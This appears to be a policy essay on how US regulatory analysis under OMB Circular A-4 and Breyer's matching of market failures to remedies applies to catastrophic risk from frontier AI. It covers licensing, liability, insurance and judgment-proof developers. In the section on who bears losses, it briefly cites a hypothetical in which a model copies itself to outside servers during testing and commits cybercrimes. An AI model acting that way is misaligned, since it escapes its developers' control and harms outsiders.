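# Matching frontier AI regulation to the market failure it is meant to correct under Circular A-4

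## What Circular A-4 requires before an agency regulates

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued Circular A-4 in September 2003 as its guide to regulatory analysis, the study in which a US federal agency sets out what a proposed rule would achieve and what it would cost. An agency that follows the Circular first explains why the rule is needed, usually by identifying a market failure, and then compares remedies. A market failure is a condition in which private exchange predictably produces an inefficient result, such as too little spending on safety.

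The order matters for AI because people with the same worry propose very different remedies. Some would make developers pay for the harm they cause. Others would require developers to publish test results or apply for a license, or would have the government fund safety research. Each proposal rests on a view, often unstated, of why developers left to themselves would take too little care. An agency writing a rule under the Circular has to state its view.

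Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk means a small or uncertain chance of mass deaths or very large economic loss, for instance because a model helps someone make a pathogen or because its operators lose control of it. Legislators need more precise definitions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are conventions. The computing threshold will become outdated as developers learn to get more capability from less computing, and $1 billion is small compared with the losses that worry people most.

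### The review office and Executive Order 12866

OMB prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. It includes the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which Congress created in 1980. OIRA's staff read significant draft rules before agencies publish them and can ask for changes or send a draft back. Most of this power comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993 and later presidents have amended but kept.

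Under the order, an agency may regulate when the law requires a rule, when a rule is necessary to interpret the law, or when there is a compelling need, such as a material failure of private markets to protect health and safety. The agency must identify the problem, which may be a failure of markets or of public institutions, and assess its significance. It must also check whether existing rules helped cause the problem, and conclude, on reasoned grounds, that the benefits of its rule justify the costs. "Justify" is looser than "exceed" and leaves room for benefits that cannot be quantified.

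Larger rules require more analysis. For any significant rule, an agency must explain why it needs the rule and assess the likely costs and benefits. A rule can be significant simply because it raises novel legal or policy issues, so a rule on frontier AI would almost certainly qualify. For economically significant rules, the agency must also quantify its analysis where feasible and compare alternatives. OMB's memorandum on the Circular's effective dates describes these rules as generally having an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The Circular took effect for them on January 1, 2004, at the proposal stage and on January 1, 2005, at the final stage.

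A rule that applied to only a handful of developers might cost them less than $100 million a year, but benefits count as effects too. A rule that cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.01 percentage points would have an expected benefit of $100 million a year, so whether a rule meets the threshold could depend on a probability that nobody knows well.

Independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, were not subject to this review until Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 extended it to them. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, gave these agencies their instructions in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025). According to Orrick's *OMB issues guidance for implementing executive order on agency accountability*, by April 21, 2025 the agencies had to begin asking OIRA whether their planned actions were significant.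 The Federal Reserve's monetary policy remains exempt.

These requirements do not bind Congress or the states. A legislature can pass an AI safety law without naming a market failure, and California did not need OIRA's approval for its act. Private parties cannot sue to enforce the Circular itself, although a court reviewing a rule may still closely examine the agency's reasoning.

### The statement of need

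*OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003) gives agencies guidance on the analysis that Executive Order 12866 requires. Joshua Bolten, then OMB's director, sent it to the heads of departments and agencies as a refinement of a 1996 "best practices" document. It divides an analysis into a statement of need, an examination of alternatives, and an evaluation of the benefits and costs of the proposal and its main alternatives.

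An agency first determines whether a statute or court order requires the rule. If so, the agency can cite that requirement as its reason for acting. It then describes the specific authority, the discretion that authority leaves, and the regulatory instruments the agency might use, such as a tax, a standard or a disclosure duty. Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to issue testing rules for frontier models. The department would not have to make its own case that markets undersupply testing, but it would still have to compare ways of testing, as far as the statute allowed.

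Without such a command, the agency explains whether it intends to correct a significant market failure or meet some other compelling public need. If it intends to correct a market failure, it describes the failure in words and, where feasible, in numbers, and shows that intervention is likely to do more good than harm. OMB names three major types of market failure.

The first type of market failure is externality, a category that also includes common property resources and public goods. An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's actions impose on another without compensation. OMB's example is a factory whose smoke damages the health and property of people nearby. Externalities persist because bargaining is expensive or property rights are unclear, an explanation that follows the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining cost nothing and everyone's property rights were clear, the factory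 and its neighbors would strike a deal without regulation. The potential victims of a catastrophe from an AI model could be almost anyone, and no one can assemble them in advance to negotiate with the developer.

Common property resources are resources, such as fisheries and the broadcast spectrum, that users can crowd or deplete. A public good is one that people can benefit from without paying and that sharing does not use up. OMB's examples are defense and basic scientific research, so an agency could count published research on AI safety as a public good without reading the Circular much more broadly.

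The second type of market failure is market power, which firms exercise when they hold output below the competitive level to get higher prices. OMB accepts that a government may approve and regulate a natural monopoly, such as local electricity distribution, where one producer can serve the market at the lowest cost. Otherwise, it warns agencies against rules that increase the market power of selected firms. Market power is a weak explanation for catastrophic risk, since few people fear that frontier developers will build too little. The warning still matters when choosing a remedy, because a costly license could protect the companies that already have one from competition.

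The third type is inadequate or asymmetric information, where buyers and others know too little, or one side of a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. Information is costly to produce, so no market supplies all of it, and OMB requires an agency to do more than show that some is missing. Advertising, warranties and third-party reviewers may supply enough. The same passage covers people who have the facts but process them badly, which OMB thinks happens often with events of low probability and high consequence. An AI catastrophe would be such an event. But OMB also notes that people may overestimate the chance of a vivid disaster as well as underestimate it, and it wants an agency to document the error carefully before regulating because of it.

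The Circular has no heading for competitive races, in which a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to rivals that do not. An agency could still regulate on this basis, since the three types of market failure the Circular lists are only the major ones. It could treat the race as an externality, arguing that each developer's haste puts pressure on its rivals and endangers the public. It could also cite another compelling public need, a category that includes privacy, fairness and making government work better. Either way, the agency has to show that the problem is significant and that a federal rule would address it better than litigation or state law.

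### The presumption against economic regulation

OMB's reasoning in the next step is that government action can do unintended harm and that even useful rules can get in the way of efficient markets. It therefore places a specially heavy burden of proof on an agency that wants any of four kinds of rule:

- price controls in a competitive market;
- quotas on production or sales in a competitive market;
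- uniform quality standards that every seller must meet, if voluntary standards or telling buyers and users about the hazard would deal with the problem adequately;
- controls on who may enter an occupation or a line of production, with exceptions for controls that are indispensable to health and safety and for those that manage common property resources.

Licensing for frontier developers is an entry control, so it belongs to the fourth kind. The health and safety exception appears to cover it, and OMB's own example of a permissible control is the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of commercial pilots. But the control must be "indispensable", so an agency would have to show that other instruments could not do the job, not just that a license would help. With pilots, regulators can draw on evidence from decades of accidents and a settled idea of what a competent pilot does. Nobody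 yet has a comparable test for a company that trains AI models, which makes it harder to prove that a license would screen out dangerous developers.

A safety floor, meaning a minimum level of precaution that binds every covered developer, falls under the third kind if it takes the form of a uniform standard. The presumption then depends on who is at risk. A warning to buyers and users can deal with a hazard they bear themselves, but it does little for outsiders who are injured when the model fails. If most of the harm from a frontier catastrophe would fall on outsiders, disclosure to customers is a poor substitute for a standard, and the case for the standard depends mainly on whether voluntary standards would suffice.

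Limits on training are harder to justify. A cap on the computing used to train a single model resembles a production quota, and OMB attached no health and safety exception to quotas. An agency might answer that the cap restricts a hazardous process rather than sales, or that so few firms train frontier models that the market is not competitive in the relevant sense. Both answers are arguable, and an agency would benefit from preparing them before it sends OIRA a draft.

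The presumption raises the standard of proof. It does not forbid any instrument, and it gives way where Congress has required a particular one.

### Alternatives, then benefits and costs

Once an agency has shown that federal action is appropriate, it draws up alternatives. A preliminary look should eliminate some, and how many to study in detail is a matter of judgment. The table lists the Circular's types of alternatives, with hypothetical examples for frontier AI.

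| Family of alternatives | What it could mean for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Choices that the statute leaves open | If Congress requires testing, whether the developer or an outsider does it |
| Compliance dates | Earlier deadlines for developers with the most capable models |
| Enforcement methods | Inspections, periodic reports or penalties |
| Degrees of stringency | Security against criminals, or also against foreign intelligence services |
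| Requirements by size of firm | Lighter duties for small developers |
| Requirements by region | Probably little, since a model released in one state is available in all |
| Performance standards in place of design standards | A limit on how far a model may help with weapons, leaving the method to the developer |
| Market-oriented approaches in place of direct controls | Fees, subsidies, tradable permits, changes in liability, or compulsory bonds and insurance |
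| Informational measures | Publication of safety test results |

Under Circular A-4, an agency should consider liability at two stages. Before proposing any federal rule, it should consider whether existing lawsuits over defective products already deal with the problem. Later, even if it has found existing law inadequate, it should consider changing the liability rules as one of the market-oriented approaches.

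An agency measures a rule's benefits and costs against a baseline, its best estimate of how the world would look without the rule. AI developers already spend money on safety and would continue some of that spending without the rule, so the agency should credit the rule only with the additional precaution. The preferred method is to express benefits and costs in dollars. Where an agency cannot value a benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. This is likely to be the practical approach for frontier AI, because its risks are poorly measured.

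The version of the Circular an agency uses makes a large difference to how much weight future harms receive. Under the 2003 version, agencies discount at 3 and 7 percent a year, while the 2023 revision set a default rate of 2 percent. Preventing a $1 billion loss thirty years from now is worth about $131 million today at 7 percent, $412 million at 3 percent and $552 million at 2 percent.

### The version in force

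The 2003 version of Circular A-4 governs again, after a 2023 revision briefly replaced it. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie) compares the April 2023 draft, which proposed the first changes since 2003, with the final text of that November. OMB (2023) announced the final text in the Federal Register on November 13. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025). Section 6(b) directs OMB's director to revoke the Circular of November 9, 2023, with all its appendices, and to reinstate the one of September 17, 2003.

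The order left the revocation to OMB, which acted within two weeks. The White House list of OMB memoranda includes M-25-15, on the rescission and reinstatement of Circular A-4, dated February 12, 2025. Six weeks later, in memorandum M-25-20, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025) told agencies that Order 12866 "remains the primary governing EO" on regulatory review and that they must keep complying with Circular A-4.

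In May 2026 OMB's *Circulars* page still listed the 2023 text of Circular A-4 and its appendices, most likely because OMB had neglected to update the page. It also listed the 2023 edition of Circular A-94, a companion guide to evaluating federal programs, although OMB had rescinded that edition by memorandum in April 2025. The listing does not put the 2023 Circular A-4 back into effect, because the director withdrew it on the president's instructions.

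Nothing suggests that OMB has replaced the 2003 text since. The White House list of memoranda runs to June 24, 2026, and none from 2026 concerns Circular A-4. The closest sets discount rates for Circular A-94. OMB's *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations* still cites Executive Order 12866 as its authority. The system was still drawing new criticism in November 2026. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) excerpts an article by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the cost-benefit analysis OIRA requires is of little use for many tax and transfer rules because it ignores their distributional and fiscal goals.

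The 2023 revision kept most of the older classification of failures but moved some boundaries. Its April draft added club goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, but which a provider can withhold from people who do not pay. Safety findings that a group of developers shares only among its members would be an example. The draft also described public goods as having benefits that spread over many people and costs that often fall on a few, whereas the 2003 text relies on the impossibility of excluding anyone. The draft treated behavioral biases as a separate reason to regulate, while the 2003 text covers them under information. An agency working on frontier AI today can make most of the same arguments, but under fewer headings.

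### The regulatory budget under Executive Order 14192

The order that restored the 2003 Circular also requires that, for each new regulation, an agency identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. Savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's costs. From fiscal year 2026, OMB caps the total cost each agency may add, and it can set the cap below zero.

Under Order 12866 and the Circular, an agency weighs a rule's benefits against its costs, but under Order 14192 it counts only costs and cost savings, which Clark told agencies to discount at 7 percent. A rule that averted a catastrophe at modest cost could easily pass the first test, and the agency could still have to find ten rules to repeal.

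This accounting also favors some instruments over others. According to Clark, an action that sets a new fee or fine without adding net costs needs no offset, because the money is a transfer. New reporting duties, recordkeeping duties, and permit conditions may need one. So a charge on risky development could be exempt from the ten-for-one rule while a disclosure duty or a license was not, regardless of which remedy would best correct the market failure.

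A frontier AI rule could be exempt if it serves a national security function, but the exemption is narrow. Clark required a benefit-cost analysis showing that better national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For an ordinary binding regulation, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is good cause to skip the usual public notice and comment, so a safety rule that went through public comment would apparently not qualify. Emergency rules and rules that Congress has ordered by an explicit deadline may get extra time to find their offsets, but they generally still have to find them.

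### Federal rules and the agencies that could write them

No federal regulation appears to require developers to take precautions against catastrophic risk from frontier AI. OMB's recent memoranda on AI cover the government's own use and purchase of it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security came closest in September 2024, when it proposed requiring companies that train very large models to report regularly on their plans, security and safety test results. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act and followed from President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule.

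Several agencies can address part of the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports, which can include chips and the files that make up a trained model, and it can survey companies about industrial capacity. The Federal Trade Commission can make rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, which are better suited to false safety claims than to pathogen risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission can require listed companies to tell investors about material risks. The Department of Homeland Security has authority over the reporting of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has expertise in testing models, but its standards are mostly voluntary.

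An agency that tried to build a general safety regime out of one of these powers would face obstacles in the courts and within the executive branch. Since 2022, the courts have required clear authorization from Congress for rules of major economic and political significance. According to Clark, Executive Order 14219 of February 2025 tells agencies to identify for repeal or change any regulation that addresses matters of such significance without clear statutory authority, and any that unjustifiably impedes technological innovation. A license or a binding safety floor for frontier developers would therefore probably need a new statute. If that statute required a particular instrument, Congress would have made the choice that the Circular otherwise leaves to an agency's analysis.

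## How a market failure points to a remedy

Congress and the agencies need a way to choose a remedy once they have identified a market failure. The best-known method comes from Stephen Breyer, who directed the staff of a 1975 Senate inquiry into airline regulation and taught law at Harvard before joining the Supreme Court in 1994.

### Breyer's matching thesis

In *Analizando el fracaso en la regulación*, the Spanish edition of a Harvard Law Review article, Breyer (1979) argued that regulation often fails because the tool does not fit the market defect it is meant to correct. He thought that reorganizing agencies, improving their procedures or appointing better people, as many reformers at the time wanted, would rarely change what regulation did to firms. He proposed settling the objective, examining the ways of reaching it, and choosing the best. He treated the unregulated market as the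 norm, so anyone who wanted the government to intervene had to show why.

Breyer matched natural monopoly, where a company without competitors can charge far more than its service costs, with the classic remedy of cost-of-service ratemaking. The regulator adds up the company's operating costs, depreciation and taxes for a reference year, adds a reasonable return on its investment, and sets prices that bring in that total. Breyer thought this a crude tool, partly because a company gains little from cutting its costs if the regulator then cuts its prices. But he judged it adequate for a single large firm with steady costs and demand, and he saw no alternative that would do much better.

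The same tool failed with natural gas. Gas prices at the well began to rise in 1950, and owners of old, cheap gas stood to make windfall profits. The market was competitive, with several large producers and hundreds of small ones in each field. After a 1954 Supreme Court decision, the Federal Power Commission nevertheless used cost-based prices to pass the windfall on to consumers. That left it with two hard problems: setting a price for new gas high enough to encourage exploration, and deciding who would get the cheap gas.

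By the winter of 1976–77, shortages had reduced deliveries by about 20 percent. The Commission tried to ration gas by type of use, but the country had some 210,000 users and more than 25,000 industrial uses. One company, Piedmont Natural Gas, found that its "interruptible" customers, who were supposed to lose their supply first, included twenty hospitals. Breyer blamed price controls for only part of the shortage, since producers could also get higher prices in unregulated markets. He thought a tax on the windfall would have worked better, because it could take the profit from old gas without holding down the price of new gas. He made a similar case against federal control of air fares and routes, which the airlines had defended as a check on "excessive competition".

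Breyer's discussion of workplace safety is closer to the dispute over AI. People who agree that workplaces are too dangerous may disagree about why. Some think employers and workers can bargain over safety, but that the two sides ignore the costs of accidents to everyone else. Others think workers know too little about the risks, or are too poor to insist on protection. Still others think people underestimate such risks even when informed. Someone who blames a lack of information will favor informing workers, while someone who thinks workers would misjudge the facts anyway will want a direct rule. Breyer argued that stating the diagnosis can turn part of a dispute over remedies into a question that evidence can settle, such as what workers actually know.

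He ended with a table that tentatively matched market failures to remedies. He suggested taxes, other market incentives or bargaining for harm to outsiders, and disclosure for inadequate information. He wanted governments to try incentives and disclosure first, and to use standards or case-by-case approval only if those did not work. A badly designed disclosure rule mostly wastes effort, but a bad standard can keep a useful product off the market.

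That ranking is less convincing for catastrophic risk because it assumes that restricting too much is the worst mistake and that a government can tighten a weak rule after seeing the results. A developer that pays too small a fee might cause a catastrophe before anyone learns that the fee was too low. Breyer's objections to standards still apply, especially the regulator's dependence on the industry for information. The federal highway safety agency spent eight years on its tire standards, and could answer some detailed questions only after it hired a man who had worked at the tire maker Uniroyal for thirty years. An agency that set standards for frontier models would probably have to recruit from the developers too.

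Breyer presented his pairings as a way to find candidates for reform, each of which would need detailed study. He was less confident about replacing standards with taxes for pollution than about his proposals for airlines and gas. Frontier AI resembles pollution more than it resembles airlines or gas, so his framework gives an agency little more than a starting point.

In *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982), Stephen Breyer preferred that the government sell rights to pollute rather than set emission standards, because standards are expensive to administer and do not distinguish between firms that can cut pollution cheaply and firms that cannot. Selling rights requires a way to measure what they cover. Regulators can measure a ton of sulfur dioxide, but there is no agreed unit of catastrophic risk, so this remedy is hard to apply to AI even if the market failure is the same.

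### Lambert's version and its critics

The law professor Thomas Lambert later turned this kind of analysis into a handbook, *How to Regulate* (2017). It has separate chapters on externalities, public goods, market power, information asymmetry, people's cognitive limits, and agency costs, which arise when someone acting for another person has different interests. Lambert asks regulators to work like physicians by identifying the disease, considering the possible remedies and their side effects, and choosing the remedy with the greatest net benefit. The side effects include rules that officials write without enough knowledge and rules that interest groups bend to their own advantage.

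He also counts the cost of reaching a decision along with the cost of getting it wrong. An agency regulating frontier AI could spend years estimating the chance of a catastrophe and still not have a number it trusted, while developers released new models. A cruder analysis that produced a reasonable rule sooner might do more good.

*Regulating Under the Rule of Law*, a review published by the Federalist Society, argues that Lambert perpetuates the mistaken assumptions behind the existing regulatory system, and proposes reforms to bring that system into line with the rule of law. On this view, helping officials choose better remedies does not fix the system's larger fault.

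There is also a practical objection. Unlike a physician, who can prescribe any approved drug, an agency has only the powers in its statute. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote its Clean Power Plan for greenhouse gases, the debate was over how far the Clean Air Act allowed it to look beyond individual power plants. No one seriously argued that the Act allowed it to tax their emissions, even though an economist might have recommended a tax.

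Congress has sometimes deliberately avoided this kind of analysis. Under an earlier approach that weighed harms and costs, EPA regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants in twenty years. In 1990 Congress switched to standards based on what pollution-control technology could achieve. The harms of frontier AI are even harder to estimate, which is an argument for using technology-based standards there too, but such standards work best when some firms already use controls that regulators know to be effective. AI developers have partial methods for testing, monitoring and securing their models, and nobody can say with confidence how much catastrophic risk each one removes.

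### How far official guidance links failures to tools

Unlike Breyer's table, the 2003 Circular explicitly ties a remedy to only one market failure, inadequate or asymmetric information. For that failure, OMB expects agencies will often prefer an informational remedy, such as a standard test, a label or a government publication. These measures leave buyers more choice than a compulsory product standard or a ban would.

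OMB's other preferences apply regardless of the type of market failure. It generally favors performance standards over design standards because they let firms look for the cheapest way to reach the required result. It also encourages agencies to explore market-oriented tools before turning to direct controls. It does not tell them to answer every externality with a tax or every public good with a subsidy, so an agency that wanted to make developers carry insurance because they ignore harm to outsiders would have to explain for itself why insurance suits that failure.

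EPA draws the connection more directly, telling its analysts in its 2024 *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* that "the underlying failure itself often suggests the most appropriate remedy". Like OMB, it wants evidence that intervention would do more good than harm, but it also wants evidence that the externality would otherwise persist. It adds that where the government should act, providing information, requiring insurance, defining liability or assigning property rights may work better than prescribing what firms do.

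EPA wrote this advice to accompany the short-lived 2023 version of the Circular, but the points above rest on ordinary economics and are consistent with the 2003 text.

Another of EPA's principles bears on how lawmakers define frontier AI. A rule should generally control emissions rather than the inputs that produce them, as long as measuring emissions does not cost too much more than measuring inputs. For AI models, computing power is an input. A rule that applies above a computing threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but officials can count computing operations far more easily than measure a model's capacity for harm. The case for using a computing threshold should therefore weaken as tests of dangerous capabilities improve.

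Members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the White House, applied the matching idea to AI in a 2023 guide. It does not represent the views of the full committee. NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* cites Breyer's book for the claim that interventions work best when they match the underlying problem. The drafters illustrate it with computing power:

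- If the worry is the environmental cost of AI, a government might tax energy-intensive computing.
- If the worry is inaccurate AI, the same tax could do harm, because researchers need computing power to find and fix errors.
- If the worry is existential risk, a government might restrict access to computing power.
- If the worry is national competitiveness, it might expand access at home.

The guide describes ten types of binding intervention, from registration and licensing to subsidies and technical assistance, and compares them with a status quo that already includes common-law liability. NAIAC also complains that people who call for regulation are often unclear about which harm they want to prevent.

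Their examples, however, match tools to harms, while the Circular calls for identifying the market failure behind each harm. "Existential risk" describes an outcome, not why a developer would take too little care to prevent it. The developer might expect other people to bear the losses, misjudge the danger, lack safety methods that nobody paid to develop, or fear losing customers to a faster rival. Limiting access to computing power might reduce the risk in all four cases, but it would leave the cause in place and could also prevent useful work. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that each harm on their list can count as a market failure, and they explain how for environmental costs but not for existential risk.

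### Removing one defect at a time

An agency can look for the cause by imagining one defect removed while everything else stays the same, and asking whether developers would then take enough care. Care is enough when further safety spending would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If removing the defect would bring developers to that point, the agency has good reason to aim its remedy at that defect.

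| Suspected defect | Change to imagine | Remedies to consider first if that change would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | The developer pays for all the harm its model causes | Liability, fees or compulsory insurance |
| Poor information | Developers, customers, insurers and officials know each model's true risk | Testing and disclosure |
| Underfunded safety research | Every developer has the methods that adequate research would have produced | Public research or subsidies |
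| Competitive races | A developer loses no ground to rivals by taking more care | A safety floor for all of them |

The test is most useful for ruling out remedies that sound reasonable. Suppose a developer publishes an accurate estimate that its new model has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe. If outsiders bear nearly all the danger, the developer and its customers may have little reason to change course, and disclosure alone would not fix the problem. Disclosure could help indirectly, for example by giving an insurer the facts it needs to set a premium, but then insurance would be the main remedy.

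Nobody can run this experiment on the whole industry, so an agency would have to rely on partial evidence. It could check whether safety spending rose after a change in liability law, or whether developers adopted a safety method once someone else had paid for it. Such comparisons rarely isolate a single cause, because several things usually change at once.

The test also has two limits. First, it can identify a defect without producing a workable remedy. An analyst can imagine a developer paying for a catastrophe in full, but a court cannot collect more than the company and its insurers have. Second, when there are several defects, removing any one of them may not be enough, so a failed test does not prove that a defect is harmless.

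### A numerical example

The following example shows how the test works. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of the real risk. A developer is about to release a model that might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can spend $0, $50 million, $150 million or $400 million on safety. Each increase in spending lowers the chance of catastrophe, but the last does so only slightly. Expected harm is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost.

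The developer's exposure is the most it could in practice be made to pay for a catastrophe. The table compares the total cost to society with the cost to two developers, one with an exposure of $20 billion and one with none. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and apply to a single model.

| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm | Cost to developer with $20 billion exposure | Cost to developer with no exposure |
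|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 | $0 |
| $50 | 1 in 200 | $1,000 | $1,050 | $150 | $50 |
| $150 | 1 in 400 | $500 | $650 | $200 | $150 |
| $400 | 1 in 500 | $400 | $800 | $440 | $400 |

Society does best when the developer spends $150 million, which brings the total cost down to $650 million. Spending $400 million would reduce the chance of catastrophe further, but the extra $250 million would prevent only $100 million of expected harm.

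A developer with $20 billion of exposure chooses to spend $50 million. Spending another $100 million would reduce its own expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, leaving it $50 million worse off overall. That spending would reduce expected harm to everyone by $500 million, so stopping at $50 million leaves society $400 million worse off than it could be. A developer with no exposure spends nothing, which leaves society $1,350 million worse off than the best choice would.

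The example assumes that the developer wants to minimize its own expected costs and knows the figures in the table, and that safety spending does not affect its sales. Real developers may care about their reputations or about the people they could hurt, and either concern would lead them to spend more on safety.

If the developer had to pay for the whole $200 billion, its costs would match society's and it would choose to spend $150 million, so harm to outsiders fully explains the shortfall. Better information would not change its choice, because it already knows the risks. The example also leaves out rivals and shared research, so a safety floor could raise spending but would have no race to stop. Real markets may well have these other defects, but the example would need new assumptions to include them.

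The best level of safety spending for society depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. It would be $400 million if the catastrophe cost $2 trillion, but $50 million if it cost $20 billion. The developer with $20 billion of exposure already spends $50 million, because it acts as if a catastrophe could cost no more than its exposure. An agency that did not know the true cost could not use this model to calculate the right amount of spending, but it could still conclude that a developer with exposure below the full harm has no financial reason to spend too much and may spend far too little.

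## Harm to outsiders that developers do not pay for

In the numerical example, the developer spends too little on safety only because other people would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. How well the example describes real developers depends on whom a catastrophe would hurt and how much of the damage the law could make a developer pay for.

### Who would bear the losses

If a terrorist group used a model to design a pathogen, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties, because customers can respond to an unsafe product by paying less for it or buying from someone else. Third parties can do neither, so most of the financial pressure to protect them has to come from the law.

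Some AI catastrophes would hit customers. In one of Trout's examples, an AI coding agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The business that bought the agent could have demanded safeguards first. In another example, a model copies itself to outside servers while its developer is still testing it, and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. That model has no customers yet who could have demanded safeguards. An agency that wanted to regulate because of harm to outsiders would have to estimate how much of the danger comes from cases like the escaped model. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause, and he blames this and competitive pressure for their neglect of safety.

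Coase's argument about bargaining, which OMB follows, comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his best-known example, a rancher's cattle trample a neighboring farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher will keep only as many cattle as are worth that cost. If it does not, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep fewer. When the two can negotiate and enforce a deal at no cost, the herd is the same size either way, and the law affects only who pays whom.

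In the numerical example, a developer with $20 billion of exposure loses $50 million if it raises its safety spending from $50 million to $150 million. The same change lowers outsiders' expected uncompensated losses by $450 million, so both sides would be better off if outsiders paid the developer between $50 million and $450 million to make the change. The upper limit is about $1.32 for each of 340 million Americans. Collecting that money would probably cost more than the amount collected, and each person would do better by letting others pay.

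Bargaining would be hard even with a cheap way to collect the money. The potential victims include people in other countries, and few of them could check whether the developer kept its promises. No one has settled whether a developer has the right to impose a small risk of catastrophe on them. Coase wanted economists to compare the real alternatives, including doing nothing, with all their costs, rather than conclude that governments should step in whenever bargaining fails.

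### What tort law already covers

Developers are already liable for some harm to outsiders, because tort law lets people sue over injuries that someone else wrongfully caused, even without a contract between them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, Lawfare, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer that carelessly releases a model may therefore have to pay for the physical injuries and property damage that follow. An agency that treated the whole cost of a catastrophe as unpaid would overstate the market failure. The unpaid part comes from three gaps in what the courts can do.

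A developer can be judgment-proof, meaning that it owes more in damages than it can pay. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that once damages would bankrupt a company, further harm no longer affects its incentives.

Injured people may also be unable to prove their case. In most lawsuits they would have to show that the developer was negligent, meaning it took less than reasonable care, and that this caused their injury. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* treats the need to prove negligence as one of the two main shortcomings of current law. Proving causation could be harder still, because a group that made a pathogen might have used several models along with published research. Weil also describes a hypothetical case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI releases something harmful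 in its hurry to stay ahead. He does not think a court could plausibly hold Meta liable.

Other catastrophes would be too large for any court to remedy afterwards. Weil told Filan (2024), in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that damages cannot compensate for harms such as human extinction, the breakdown of the legal system and uninsurable losses. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios like these. Nobody can measure that share, but if he is right, ordinary damages would not address the largest part of the problem.

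Each gap needs a different remedy. Insurance or larger reserves can help when a company would run out of money, but they don't help a victim who cannot show which model caused the harm. Easier rules of proof would help that victim, but they wouldn't give the company more money to pay damages. If a catastrophe might leave no working courts, the developer has to pay beforehand or the government has to control the dangerous activity directly.

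### Whether developers could pay $20 billion

Trout tested whether the leading developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay a sudden $20 billion liability. He chose that figure because commercial insurers would cover at most about that much for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions, and some companies hold several.

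Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but he reports that it did not fund the research. His finding does not obviously serve that interest, because judgment-proofness is the standard reason for requiring companies to buy insurance.

Using figures mostly from mid-2025, Trout found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail the test. Each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought $20 billion could plausibly bankrupt many of the startups. Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, and most of its assets were software, know-how and employees who could leave. OpenAI expected $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and had a valuation of $300 billion, but it was losing money and would probably have had to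 raise the money from investors.

The largest startups have grown much larger since then. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, more than six times the figure Trout used. Both are now more likely to pass the test, but smaller developers may still fail it.

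But revenue is a poor guide to what a company could pay. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. A $20 billion judgment would roughly equal six months of such losses, and investors willing to fund growth might not be willing to fund damages. A company's valuation is also a poor guide, because it is an estimate of future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out.

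Losses can also change how much care a company takes before any accident. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which owners who go bankrupt lose their future profits as well as their current assets. If lawsuits are the main threat to the company's survival, it may take more care than is efficient. But if it is more likely to fail because it cannot earn enough, it takes even less care than the simple theory of judgment-proofness predicts, since spending money on safety brings bankruptcy closer. A startup that depends on new investment could well be in the second position.

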